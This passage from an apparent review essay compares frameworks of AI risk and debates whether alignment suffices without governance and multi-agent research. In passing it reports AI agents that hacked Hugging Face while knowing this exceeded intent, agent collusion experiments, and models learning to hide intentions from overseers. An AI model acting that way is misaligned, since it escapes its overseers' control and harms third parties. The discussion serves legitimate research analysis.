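Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from widespread use of very capable AI across society and the economy. They warn that the European Union's AI Act uses the term differently. They give alignment no category or heading of its own. Misaligned AI would come under loss of control, which shares a category with everyday failures such as invented facts and faulty code.

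The eight risks do not include war or concentration of power, although an Indian minister writes in a foreword that the edition looks at AI's effects on concentration of power. A government that used AI to stay in office forever would come partly under manipulation, but the list has no heading for surveillance or repression. The competing companies would come partly under jobs and human autonomy. But the main concerns there include people trusting AI too readily or letting their critical thinking weaken, and a company could sacrifice everything its workers value without either of those things happening. Bengio and colleagues discuss competitive pressure as an obstacle to managing risks rather than as a risk in itself.

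The writers deliberately limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, so these omissions don't show that they considered the subjects unimportant. The previous edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

### Shared items and the author's field

Failures of competence are the most widely shared item beside alignment, appearing in some form on five of the six maps, all except Karnofsky's. Economic disruption appears by name on four. Races between developers also come up often, usually as a cause of other dangers.

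Newer maps give misuse more weight than older ones. Dafoe mentions it in passing, and neither Christiano's map nor Karnofsky's has a part for it. Misuse is one of the two areas DeepMind plans for, and four of the eight risks on the international list are forms of it. One likely reason is that the danger has become more concrete. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

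Both DeepMind's paper and the international report include misuse, ordinary malfunctions and AI that escapes human control, a division that *Alignment is not all you need* describes as likely to be obvious to people in AI safety. Dictatorship, war and the gradual loss of values, which took up much of Dafoe's attention, have no clear place in this division. Six maps are too few to establish a trend, especially as DeepMind's paper and the international report were written with narrower aims. The maps are also far from independent. Karnofsky advised Dafoe on his agenda, and Dafoe contributed to DeepMind's paper and informally reviewed the international report.

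Each map reflects its author's background. Christiano, an alignment researcher, splits alignment six more times but doesn't split the impacts of AI. Dafoe, who had studied war between great powers, is the only one of the first three to name war. Karnofsky, who had already written about digital people, is the only one of the three to name their moral status. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* treats the difficulty of alignment as one of the "technical parameters" of AI governance, alongside forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

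People may have chosen their fields because they already thought those problems mattered most, so their training doesn't necessarily explain which problems they see. A map's purpose also affects what it includes. Dafoe put his name to DeepMind's paper even though it has no heading on war, since a company planning its own research has good reason to concentrate on what a company can do.

None of the six maps has a separate part for the harm that success in one part can cause in another, such as when reliably obedient AI helps a dictator. Dafoe comes closest when he identifies security and autonomy as two crucial principles that conflict.

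The maps also leave a gap between alignment and the moral status of digital minds. Karnofsky asks what rules should govern engineering minds, such as minds that always support one political party. Alignment researchers also engineer motivations when they try to make an AI system want what its operator wants. If such a system can have interests of its own, somebody needs to ask whether it is acceptable to create a mind that wants to obey. Karnofsky lists misaligned AI and new forms of life as separate issues, and none of the other five maps has a part on the interests of AI systems.

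## Can alignment be worked on apart from the other parts?

In December 2020, Rohin Shah defended working separately on "single-single" alignment, in which one AI system serves one person or organisation. He thought Christiano's views were similar. Shah accepted that solving this problem wouldn't guarantee that AI goes well, but he had four reasons for concentrating on it.

Shah considered alignment an unusually crisp technical problem. A researcher who wants to be sure that a trained system isn't trying to hurt anyone doesn't need to forecast what governments will do or how the public will feel about AI. A solution would also help groups. If the citizens of a town shared an AI system and wanted it to treat them fairly, they would benefit greatly from a way to build systems that aim at what people mean by fairness. Shah thought that governments, courts, police and antitrust authorities could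 handle most of the remaining problems better than technical researchers could. He was also far better suited to technical work, so he did that and supported the people who did the rest.

Karnofsky put misaligned AI first partly because the other issues would hardly matter after an AI takeover. Shah's reasons for focusing on alignment concern how to divide the labour, so they would hold even if misalignment were a smaller danger than war. His reason based on his own skills wouldn't apply to someone with different skills, such as a lawyer. His reason about existing institutions matters most, because if courts and regulators can't cope, the technical work he leaves out may be urgent. Shah expected Andrew Critch to disagree with him most on that point, and wasn't totally sure why.

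### Many people and many systems

Critch, a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), had published the opposing case with David Krueger that May, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). CHAI (2020) announced the report as an attempt to explain how 29 directions in AI research bear on existential risk. ARCHES describes the use of AI as delegation and classifies it by the number of people and then the number of AI systems, from single-single to multi-multi. A company counts as one person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

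Critch and Krueger argue that single-single delegation to a very powerful system wouldn't last. Outsiders would want a share of control. The creators might never have decided what to do with such a system, perhaps because they didn't expect to succeed, and could disagree about it. They would also have commercial reasons to sell copies, and other laboratories would try to build their own.

People might manage this without any special technical preparation. Countries agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But 14 years would be slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI, and other precedents are worse. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had tactics suited to them. The 2010 flash crash, which Dafoe also cites, came from interactions between competing firms'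 trading programs. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might improve, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES) recommends studying the technical side of multi-multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need it. It presents this as a value judgement, not a prediction. The recommendation is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't settle how many researchers should leave alignment to do this work.

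One of their scenarios shows how a team's careful work could fail to keep even its own system safe. A company runs an AI system that manages machine learning projects but lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, which the system learns about and uses to gain that ability. The system is now too powerful for anyone to stop, but nobody has made a coordinated effort to align a system that powerful.

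Critch went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021), with stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or system is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else, and competition keeps them all producing. A reader asked when a company truly aligned with its shareholders would start using its resources against their interests.

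A company might always serve its shareholders faithfully, and they could still lose. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn its own shareholders $10 million by polluting, and each company's pollution does $20 million of damage, spread equally across the shareholders of all 1,000. A faithful company pollutes, because its own shareholders bear only $20,000 of the damage it causes. If every company pollutes, each company's shareholders gain $10 million and lose $20 million. They would all be better off if they agreed to limit pollution, and AI systems that served them well might help them do so.

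### What Critch and Christiano dispute

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch scored ten research areas by how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | People | AI systems | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people prefer | One | One | 1/10 |
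| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | None | One | 1/10 |
| Training many systems together | None | Many | 2/10 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | None | One | 3/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | One | One | 4/10 |
| Human–robot interaction | One | One | 6/10 |
| Fairness | Many | One | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Many | One | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | One | One | 8/10 |
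| Accountability | Many | Many | 8/10 |

These scores depend more on the number of people than on the number of AI systems. Areas whose simplest case involves no people average 2, those with one person average 4.75, and those with many people average 7. Critch still gave interpretability, a single-single area, one of the two highest scores. He thought its most important use might be to let institutions see into each other's AI systems, which would help them cooperate.

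Critch gave preference learning, an important part of alignment research, one of the two lowest scores. He expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements, and he considered work on alignment generally unhelpful for similar reasons. He also thought it would lead to powerful systems being released sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties.

In reply, Christiano fully agreed that there were many important problems "even if we can align AI". But he thought Critch had left out the standard argument for alignment, which is that developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to release systems that very competently do something nobody wants.

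They also disagreed about how progress affects release dates. Suppose a company launches a product as soon as its reliability reaches 90 out of 100. Research that improves reliability brings the launch forward, but customers still get a product that scores 90. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If the company launches when reliability and speed add up to 150, better research on reliability can give customers a slower but more reliable product. Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that he treats it as the only factor. Neither offered data, although the history of actual launches could help answer the question.

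Their larger disagreement is about the world after alignment succeeds. Critch expects an "alignment revolution", in which companies sell powerful aligned systems widely and society becomes too complicated for people to follow. Events would move too fast for human supervision, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account. Christiano suggested making AI systems better at representing people's interests as they try to understand and change society, which he considered largely a single-single problem. Critch disagreed because he thought "turning up the volume" on everybody's individual power doesn't make society healthier and could hasten its destruction. He wanted systems that fit into society because other people can see how they work and that they are beneficial and fair.

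Christiano suggested improving the relevant institutions directly, in anticipation of AI, and making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society. He ranked the latter among the most important research outside alignment. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either job. Critch thought it would be a terrible idea to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied the questions themselves couldn't check the answers.

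They agree that alignment isn't enough, but disagree about whether institutions would cope by default with help from aligned AI and, if not, how much today's technical research could improve those institutions' chances.

Critch's best argument against leaving the rest to institutions is that institutions also depend on technical research. Regulators seldom demand what engineers say is impossible. Companies can dismiss a rule as unreasonable if nobody will know how to meet it for another ten years, but dismissing it is harder when researchers have already published a method. Critch therefore wants computer scientists to anticipate what the public will demand of AI and start work on it early, so that the courts and regulators Shah relies on have something feasible to require.

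A reader of Critch's post pointed out that most such demands will require companies to make their systems satisfy some loosely worded property, such as fairness. Engineers would have to train a system to satisfy it, then make sure that the system still does so in unfamiliar conditions. Both tasks fall largely within the two areas that Critch scored lowest. This reply is persuasive about methods, but the public still has to decide which properties to demand, and a method for making a system fair doesn't settle what fairness requires when people disagree.

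After Critch's 2021 post, Shah guessed that an additional technical researcher would still do more good by working on intent alignment. But he thought that, for any particular person, it mattered more which topic interested them more. Governments have since begun to study how AI systems interact as a separate subject. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, treats failures in agent interaction separately from failures in governance practices.

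### Could alignment techniques make misuse worse?

Critch worried that alignment research would speed up the release of AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, worry that it could also make a released system more useful to people who want to do harm. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may take over, but the people who control an aligned one may use it to dominate everyone else.

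The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that this follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the definition is enough to show this. An AGI could be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, so that there would be no one outside that group to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a dictator's long and complicated plans. They therefore examine the techniques that developers use.

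The most direct of these is representation engineering. Researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then insert those patterns to make the model more honest. The same method could make it less honest or more inclined to seek power. This requires access to the model's internals, so for now the danger comes mainly from developers and from anyone who steals a model or downloads one that its developer has published in full.

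Most chatbots learn good behaviour from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to train it to give answers that people prefer. In constitutional AI, another model supplies the feedback. Developers usually want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a helpful and honest model is also more useful to someone who wants to poison people. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users regularly get around it with cleverly worded requests, and a small amount of further training can undo its effect. Someone who can retrain a model can also use feedback to teach it harmful aims. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

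Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which means that people can correct them after they have been built. A corrigible system lets its developers repair a mistake in its goals, but it may also let a government that seizes the developer's offices replace those goals. An AGI with fixed goals that included resisting misuse would be much harder to redirect, but also harder to repair if its developers had chosen those goals badly.

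Alignment can also be static, meaning that a system's goals match people's goals now, or dynamic, meaning that they keep matching as people change their minds. Dynamic alignment protects better against takeover, but a would-be dictator also needs it for a plan with many steps, since the system will keep up with each change of plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind the feedback methods produce.

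Robustness research leads least directly to misuse, because it doesn't give anyone a new way to choose a system's goals. It aims to keep behaviour stable when the system receives strange or hostile inputs, including requests designed to trick it.

They conclude that some influential techniques probably do raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. They mainly compare against a world in which nobody has aligned AI at all, where catastrophic misuse might be practically impossible because nobody could make a system follow a plan. That comparison doesn't show how much one more improvement adds to the danger. Companies need these techniques to make products that people will buy, so they would probably develop many of them even if everyone worried about safety stopped helping. Users can easily defeat safeguards, yet companies have released models anyway. This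 also bears on Critch's argument with Christiano, because it shows that resistance to misuse, at least, has not been a requirement for every product.

A technique that makes misuse more likely can still be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that it cuts the chance of a takeover from 20% to 10% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 8%. If the two can't both happen, the combined risk falls from 25% to 18%. If misuse rose to 20% instead, the combined risk would rise to 30%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that the decision depends on how large these changes are, and they don't recommend giving up on alignment.

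As a solution, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for methods that make takeover less likely without giving anyone fine-grained control over what a system does. Robustness is one candidate. Another is AI control, a set of safeguards intended to work even if a system is trying to get around them. Developers might also build systems whose goals are limited in time and scope, or systems that rely on habits instead of planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want alignment papers to include a short assessment of how people could misuse the technique, and safety tests to consider misuse by developers and thieves as well as by ordinary users.

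AI control isn't alignment in Christiano's sense, so part of their solution falls outside the alignment branch of his tree, and the rest of their advice is even further from it. They think less racing, independent risk assessments and clear liability for harm would probably reduce both dangers, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. Publishing powerful models in full is an exception, because it helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but also helps anyone who wants to do harm. They see a reason to put more weight on social measures than on narrow technical ones, because social measures involve fewer such conflicts.

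### Does alignment carry over to groups?

Critch and Krueger warned that aligned systems might do harm together. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, generalizes this, arguing that alignment "does not compose". A group of aligned AI systems may not be aligned as a group, and even an aligned group may not make things go well once it interacts with other groups, governments and markets. Developers would therefore have to establish alignment again at every level.

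Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites several experiments on groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues used models that Anthropic had trained to follow written ethical principles, and found that organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but with less ethical solutions. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them talk privately. Some agents then pursued conflicting goals and the group did worse, although talk of collusion didn't always lead to action. Bajaj and colleagues changed a group's decisions just by changing the order in which agents interacted. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents that tend to conform could drive a whole population towards the opposite of each agent's default position.

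Großmann admits that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none shows that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. This is a serious gap. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, count an agent as aligned if it sticks to its own default opinion, which has little to do with serving an operator.

We don't need an experiment to see that the principle holds for AI systems that serve different people. The polluting companies are one example, and Großmann gives a more ordinary one. People have always been able to send a public authority hundreds of comments, but it took time and effort. If everyone's AI assistant writes hundreds, officials can't deal with them all, even though every assistant has done exactly what its user wanted.

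The principle is less convincing for systems that all serve the same person. A system trying to do what that person wants should keep trying when it has colleagues. The group may still fail because its members misunderstand one another, but Christiano would count that as a lack of competence. If a system abandons its principles because its colleagues do, it was aligned only under the conditions in which it was tested. Großmann quotes an agent from an incident in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The agent recognised that the attack was outside what people had intended, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". The evaluation group METR called this a misalignment incident, so it is a poor example of aligned agents going wrong together, but it does show why testing agents one at a time isn't enough.

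Großmann also warns that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Critch had similarly calculated that to be just 55% sure that a million operations will all be safe, one needs to be about 99.99994% sure of each, on average. Such a high standard matters if a single failure could be catastrophic, but a much lower one may be good enough if most failures are small and people can repair them.

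Researchers may still be able to study the alignment of a single system separately, but for these reasons they can't safely assume that a system that passed its tests alone will behave well among thousands of others. Großmann still sees value in alignment research, but he doesn't want society to wait for a complete solution before strengthening its institutions.

### Whose intentions, and which values?

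Adam Jones's *Alignment is not all you need* lists three problems that would remain even if alignment were solved: coordination between developers, the distribution of power, and an economy in which AI does all the work. One reader objected that if AI is aligned with human values, people don't need to keep control of the economy, because AI will use its resources for their benefit. The reader also doubted that a company would fail to use a working alignment method, since anyone who made that mistake would die.

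Jones answered that he mainly meant intent alignment, with the system's creators as its operators. Such a system might work very well for them and badly for everyone else. He agreed that if alignment meant acting in humanity's best interests, it would probably be enough to solve the problems of power and economics. But coordination would then be harder, because a company that wanted only to protect itself could stop at building a system that served its own interests. The reader conceded that the objection had used "alignment" in two senses.

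The wider definition moves the questions of who holds power and who gets an income into the alignment problem, but somebody still has to answer them, so it doesn't reduce the total work. Jones preferred the narrow definition because it makes the task easier to divide. The reader then suggested doing the work in stages, with whoever wins the race using obedient AI to build a second system aligned with human values. During the first stage, the outcome would depend entirely on the winner's good intentions, so the question of who holds power would remain.

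Critch and Krueger call an AI that is too powerful for humanity to stop "misaligned" if its deployment would make human survival impossible. A system that wiped out humanity on its operator's orders would be misaligned by this definition, though aligned by Christiano's.

In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find three broad concepts of alignment in machine learning research. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

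| Concept | What needs to be aligned | Aligned with what | Can technical researchers work on it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developer's intentions | Mostly |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | A moral or social standard | No, because they need to know how the system affects society |
| Takeover Avoidance | The aims of future, highly capable systems | Aims that don't lead to a takeover | Mostly, until somebody has to decide whether to deploy a system |

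Under Task Reliability, incompetence counts as misalignment, so there is no boundary between the first two branches of Christiano's tree. Social Judiciousness includes much of what he calls coping with impacts. Christiano's definition of alignment overlaps with parts of Task Reliability and Takeover Avoidance, the two concepts that researchers can most easily work on in isolation.

Progress on one concept can be a setback for another. A recommendation system that gets more clicks does what its developer wants but may make users addicted. Researchers who worry about misinformation want chatbots to invent fewer facts, while those who fear an AI takeover may worry that a better-informed system would be better at deceiving its overseers. Training a model to keep offensive thoughts out of its written reasoning may please customers but also teach the model to hide its intentions.

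Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several purposes, such as removing harmful material from training data or having outsiders evaluate a model. They argue only that the priorities compete in some cases. They don't measure how often this happens, so their examples show that conflicts are possible but not that they are common or severe. They suggest studying, for example, whether methods that reduce invented facts also increase the abilities a system would need for deception.

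LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, divides the sources of misalignment differently. A system may have the wrong objective, people may lack information about what it is doing, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. Researchers can analyse these problems separately, and fixing one doesn't guarantee progress on the others, but in practice they make each other worse. For example, a police force that uses arrest records to predict crime has chosen a poor measure, because the records also reflect where officers have patrolled. The choice also hides what the system is doing from the people it affects, and the neighbourhoods that suffer most from the resulting mistakes have the least opportunity to correct them.

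## How often do later works that cite these maps leave out the other parts?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how later works cite Christiano, Dafoe and Karnofsky's maps, so it is hard to say how often they leave out the other parts. In a sample of six citing works, three kept the other parts, one named them and set them aside, and two used only one part of the map. None of the six treated the other parts as belonging to alignment.

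The closest published research counts papers by subject. *AI safety* (2020), which covers about 20 years of publications, found strong growth in both technical safety and AI ethics, with interpretability contributing the most. The leading technical safety journal published 249 papers and the leading ethics journal published 32. There were too few papers on AI governance to rank journals meaningfully.

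*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025. After adjusting for shared authorship, it attributes 438 papers on safety and reliability to academic institutions (14% of their generative AI papers) and 255 to companies (20% of theirs). The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and gave policy and governance low priority.

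These figures measure which subjects people research, not how they describe the subjects they don't research. A company could publish only on alignment and still begin every paper with an accurate account of Dafoe's agenda.

### Six citing works

Web searches for works from 2019 to 2026 that cite the maps found only six whose wording clearly shows how the author used the map. The target was ten citing works for each map.

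| How the work uses the map | Christiano | Dafoe | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the other parts | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Names them and sets them aside | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses one part only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbs them into alignment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites the map for an unrelated point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Shah kept all three top-level branches of Christiano's slide when he summarised it in 2019. *Mapping the Conceptual Territory in AI Existential Safety and Alignment*, a post from late 2020, redrew Christiano's tree and then set aside two of those branches. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the alignment tax uses only the alignment branch.

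Perry and Uuk's *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019) cites Dafoe's map and keeps his three clusters of questions. Leech and colleagues keep his four sources of catastrophe. Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) mentions only international coordination from the map.

Three of these six works keep the other parts. Even if the six were a random sample of everything that cites the maps, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Finding no examples of a category is no stronger evidence. If 30% of all citing works absorbed the other parts into alignment, a random sample of six would still contain no examples about 12% of the time. Estimating a share to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 works.

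The six works aren't a random sample, either. Web searches favour texts that are free to read and discuss a map at some length, and an author who writes more about a map is probably more likely to mention all of it. The works on Christiano also come from a small community whose members read one another. Shah, who wrote one of them, commented on another before its author finished revising it.

Bibliographies would supply many more examples, but they don't show why an author cited a text or what the author took from it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) and *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) both list Dafoe's agenda among their references, and the counts leave both papers out. Both entries give the numbers 1442 and 1443 as if they were a journal's volume and page, though the agenda is not a journal article and has fewer than 100 pages. Both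 entries were most likely copied from the same faulty database record. That doesn't mean the authors hadn't read the agenda, since careful readers also copy references.

Karnofsky's column is empty partly because his map isn't among his best-known writings on the subject. His six issues appear in a post separate from *The "most important century" blog post series*, so an author can properly cite the series without mentioning power imbalances or digital people. The Alignment Newsletter, for example, featured the series among its highlights. *Advanced AI governance* uses the phrase "most important" century in a list of evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, where the question is how likely it is that we live in such a century, and the rights of digital people aren't relevant to that question.

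### Christiano's tree, redrawn

"Mapping the Conceptual Territory" is an attempt at a mental map on which to place each new paper and see how it might help AI go well. The post builds on talks by Christiano and Shah and reproduces Christiano's tree beside its own, so readers can check what has changed.

The post opens with the question of which goal belongs at the top of the tree. If the goal is to avoid an existential catastrophe, work on competence may do more harm than good, because a system that can't do much can't threaten humanity. But competence is necessary for the best possible outcome, since a harmless but useless system can't cure diseases. The post keeps Christiano's wording, "make AI go well", and so keeps competence on the map. It credits Critch and Krueger with clarifying the difference between the two goals.

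The post then briefly explains why it sets aside two of the three branches. It leaves competence to the many researchers who already work on it, and it treats coping with impacts as "mostly outside the scope" because Christiano's interest is in technical work. But it also calls good governance critical, both for avoiding existential risks and for achieving the best outcomes, so the passage gives no reason to think Christiano considered alignment enough.

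One of the new tree's two additions is "deconfusion" research, MIRI's term for work that makes a subject clear enough to think about without constantly talking nonsense. Its supporters compare alignment to a Moon landing attempted before anyone understood Newtonian mechanics. Those engineers would need a theory of motion before they could usefully argue about rocket designs. Similarly, research on what it means for a machine to have a goal wouldn't make any system safe by itself, but it might help people see which safety proposals could work.

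The other addition is delegation, from Critch and Krueger. Christiano's alignment branch becomes a special case in which one person delegates to one AI system. The post argues that delegation extends to groups more naturally than alignment does. It is unclear what it would mean for 50 AI systems to be "aligned" with 1,000 people who disagree, but people already understand what it means for one group to delegate to another, as when shareholders rely on a board or a city hires a construction firm.

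This change complicates the decision to set aside coping with impacts. In his comments on the post, Shah noted that Christiano's diagram puts problems involving many people and many AI systems under coping with impacts. The redrawn tree puts some of those problems beside alignment. Suppose two companies' trading systems each follow their owners' wishes but together cause a market crash. The old tree would class the crash as an impact for society to cope with, while the new one would also class it as a failure of delegation, which makes it part of the technical subject that the post sets out to cover.

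Even so, the post discusses groups only briefly and examines single-single alignment in much greater depth. One reason the author gives is that there wasn't much existing work on groups to discuss. The post's diagram is broader than Christiano's, but the text covers less than the diagram does. Classifying the post by its diagram would put it among the works that keep the other parts, raising that total from three to four. The table classifies it by its text, because that is where the author explains what the post will leave out.

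This depth lets the post separate several meanings of "alignment" that David Krueger had distinguished. An AI system is "holistically" aligned with a person if the two ultimately value the same things. It is "parochially" aligned if it wants to carry out a particular task in the way that person would like. It is "sufficiently" aligned if pursuing its goals wouldn't create a serious existential risk, even if those goals differ from the person's own. Christiano's intent alignment is a fourth meaning.

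How much an author leaves out by writing only about alignment depends on which definition of alignment the author has in mind. An assistant that obediently helped its operator start a nuclear war would be intent-aligned, but it would probably not be "sufficiently aligned", because that definition refers to the danger that the assistant's goals create. Someone who applies that second definition to Christiano's tree could easily think the branch for coping with impacts is redundant.

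### Three uses of Dafoe's agenda

Perry and Uuk cite Dafoe's agenda for dividing their subject into AI safety and AI governance, and then describe the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. Their description of the technical landscape covers what AI can do and how its progress depends on resources. It omits safety, which Dafoe included in that part of his agenda. But Dafoe also separated safety from governance in a footnote, so Perry and Uuk made a fair choice between two arrangements he offered.

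Perry and Uuk describe Dafoe's whole agenda to show that something is missing from it. Researchers had mostly asked which problems AI would cause and what governments should do about them, an approach Perry and Uuk compare to correcting the world from above. They argue that the agenda neither considers how the policymaking process can distort a proposal nor defines policy implementation. They acknowledge that Dafoe touches on the subject, for instance by observing that public opinion can affect technology policy and that institutions can drift from their original mission. They propose adding a new subfield, AI policymaking strategy, alongside his three clusters.

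One example is a proposal to build a limited AI system that monitors the world for attempts to create superintelligence. A government would first have to pass a law. The legislature might change the proposal until it no longer did what its designers intended, or officials might gradually start using the system to monitor other things. A researcher who asked only whether such surveillance would work would miss both dangers.

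Perry and Uuk argue that different policies provoke different kinds of opposition, even when they serve the same purpose. A basic income and safety standards might both reduce the risks from AI. But a basic income would probably divide the whole country because it moves large amounts of money between social classes, while safety standards would mostly concern regulators, experts and businesses. Some policies, such as creating an advisory body, may therefore be worth attempting early because they use little political capital or make later ones easier. A list of ideal institutions doesn't show the order in which to attempt reforms.

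Leech and colleagues use a different part of the agenda. In a discussion of why AI is unusually hard to govern, they call it "a technology which can misuse itself" and list all four of Dafoe's sources of catastrophe, though not quite accurately. They narrow his concern about war between great powers to nuclear war. They also present the four as additions to catastrophes such as a misaligned AI that seeks power, even though misaligned AI is one of the four. A reader would still learn that Dafoe worried about much more than alignment.

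Dasdan covers the agenda in one sentence, as he does most works in his review of earlier research. He writes that Dafoe analysed the challenges of AI governance, "identifying the need for international coordination on development and deployment". This is accurate and is the part of the agenda that Dasdan needs, but it leaves out domestic politics, jobs, the choice of values and the technical landscape. Some of the omitted material bears directly on Dasdan's argument.

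Dasdan's subject is what he calls a structural tragedy, in which people make individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. He gives five conditions for one:

- Several independent players each control their own decisions.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
- Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
- All the players would be better off if everyone showed restraint than if nobody did.
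- Nobody can effectively enforce an agreement.

Dasdan applies these conditions to working hours as well as AI. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would eventually work 15 hours a week, or about 780 hours a year. Output per hour has since grown roughly eightfold, but people typically still work between 1,350 and 2,200 hours a year. Dasdan argues that this is because a company that gives its staff more leisure will lose ground to competitors that use the same technology to expand.

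That closely resembles Dafoe's value erosion from competition. Dasdan discusses this danger at length, but his summary of the agenda doesn't mention it, so a reader would have no reason to look in the agenda for earlier thinking about it.

The summary also affects how original Dasdan's contribution appears. He writes that earlier work on AI governance lacks a formal analysis of why coordination fails. That may be true of formal analysis, since Dafoe offers no theorem. But Dasdan's conditions about enforcement and the rewards of seeking an advantage largely overlap with Dafoe's conditions for international cooperation.

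Countries don't agree on what a treaty about AI should contain, a difficulty that Dafoe includes and Dasdan's model leaves out. Dasdan gives every player a choice between restraint and seeking an advantage, as if everyone already knew what restraint was. That may be a reasonable simplification for fishing quotas, but restraint in AI could mean smaller models, slower releases, more testing or a ban on military uses, and a country might accept one of these and reject another. Dafoe's questions about ideal governance are partly about how to reach agreement on this.

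The model also assumes that every player prefers general restraint to a race. Suppose there are three companies, and each one that races gains 3 units and reduces each rival's total by 2. If all three race, each gains 3 and loses 4, ending up 1 unit worse off than if nobody had raced, so they have a reason to make an enforceable agreement. But if one company values its gain from racing at 5 units, it comes out 1 unit ahead in a general race and doesn't want to stop. The developers whom Karnofsky described in 2025 as happy to accept the risks may be in this position. Persuasion, domestic law or compensation might change such a company's mind, and domestic politics is one of the parts of Dafoe's agenda that the summary omits.

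Dasdan's omission matters because he goes on to say what the earlier literature lacks. It doesn't make his sentence false, and a literature review need not describe every part of a long agenda. Perry and Uuk also claim to have found a gap, but they first describe the agenda in enough detail for readers to judge whether the gap is real.

### When governance becomes part of alignment

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023), by Ji and colleagues, covers governance but treats it as part of alignment. It divides the field into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment means training systems to be aligned, using feedback and methods that help them behave well in unfamiliar conditions. Backward alignment means checking whether the trained systems are aligned, which the survey calls assurance, and governing them. The two form a cycle, because what people learn from checking and governing one system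 becomes a requirement for training the next.

In Ji and colleagues' survey, governance is one of the main components of alignment, whereas on Christiano's tree it helps people pay the alignment tax and cope with the impacts of AI. They propose their own structure instead of summarising any of the three maps, so the survey isn't in the counts, but it shows what a work in the class "absorbs them into alignment" might look like.

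The survey's broader use of "alignment" is useful because a student who learns about the subject from it will also learn about audits and regulation, which a textbook on training methods alone might leave out. It also reflects how these kinds of work depend on each other, since regulators need tests to enforce a rule and developers need to know the rule to train for it.

But readers can misunderstand a claim, even one quoted accurately, when it moves from one scheme to the other. Suppose a government adviser reads that "solving alignment" would prevent most catastrophes from AI. The claim is fairly plausible if the writer counts regulation and international agreements as part of alignment. An adviser who understands alignment as a property of a trained model, however, may take it as a reason to spend the whole budget on technical research.

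In the survey's scheme, governance is mainly a way to manage the risks of misaligned or unsafe systems. A treaty on how countries may use perfectly obedient weapons, or a law on whether digital people may vote, fits that scheme much less well. An author could therefore include governance under alignment and still leave out most of what Dafoe and Karnofsky place alongside alignment.

Counting papers by topic can also hide work that is filed under another heading. "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" put several papers on flattery and persuasion by chatbots under alignment and other headings, but also listed them separately so that readers could see how much work there was on those behaviours. Without the separate list, a table of topics would have made alignment research look larger and research on chatbots' effects on their users look smaller.

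### Narrowing, distortion and misquotation

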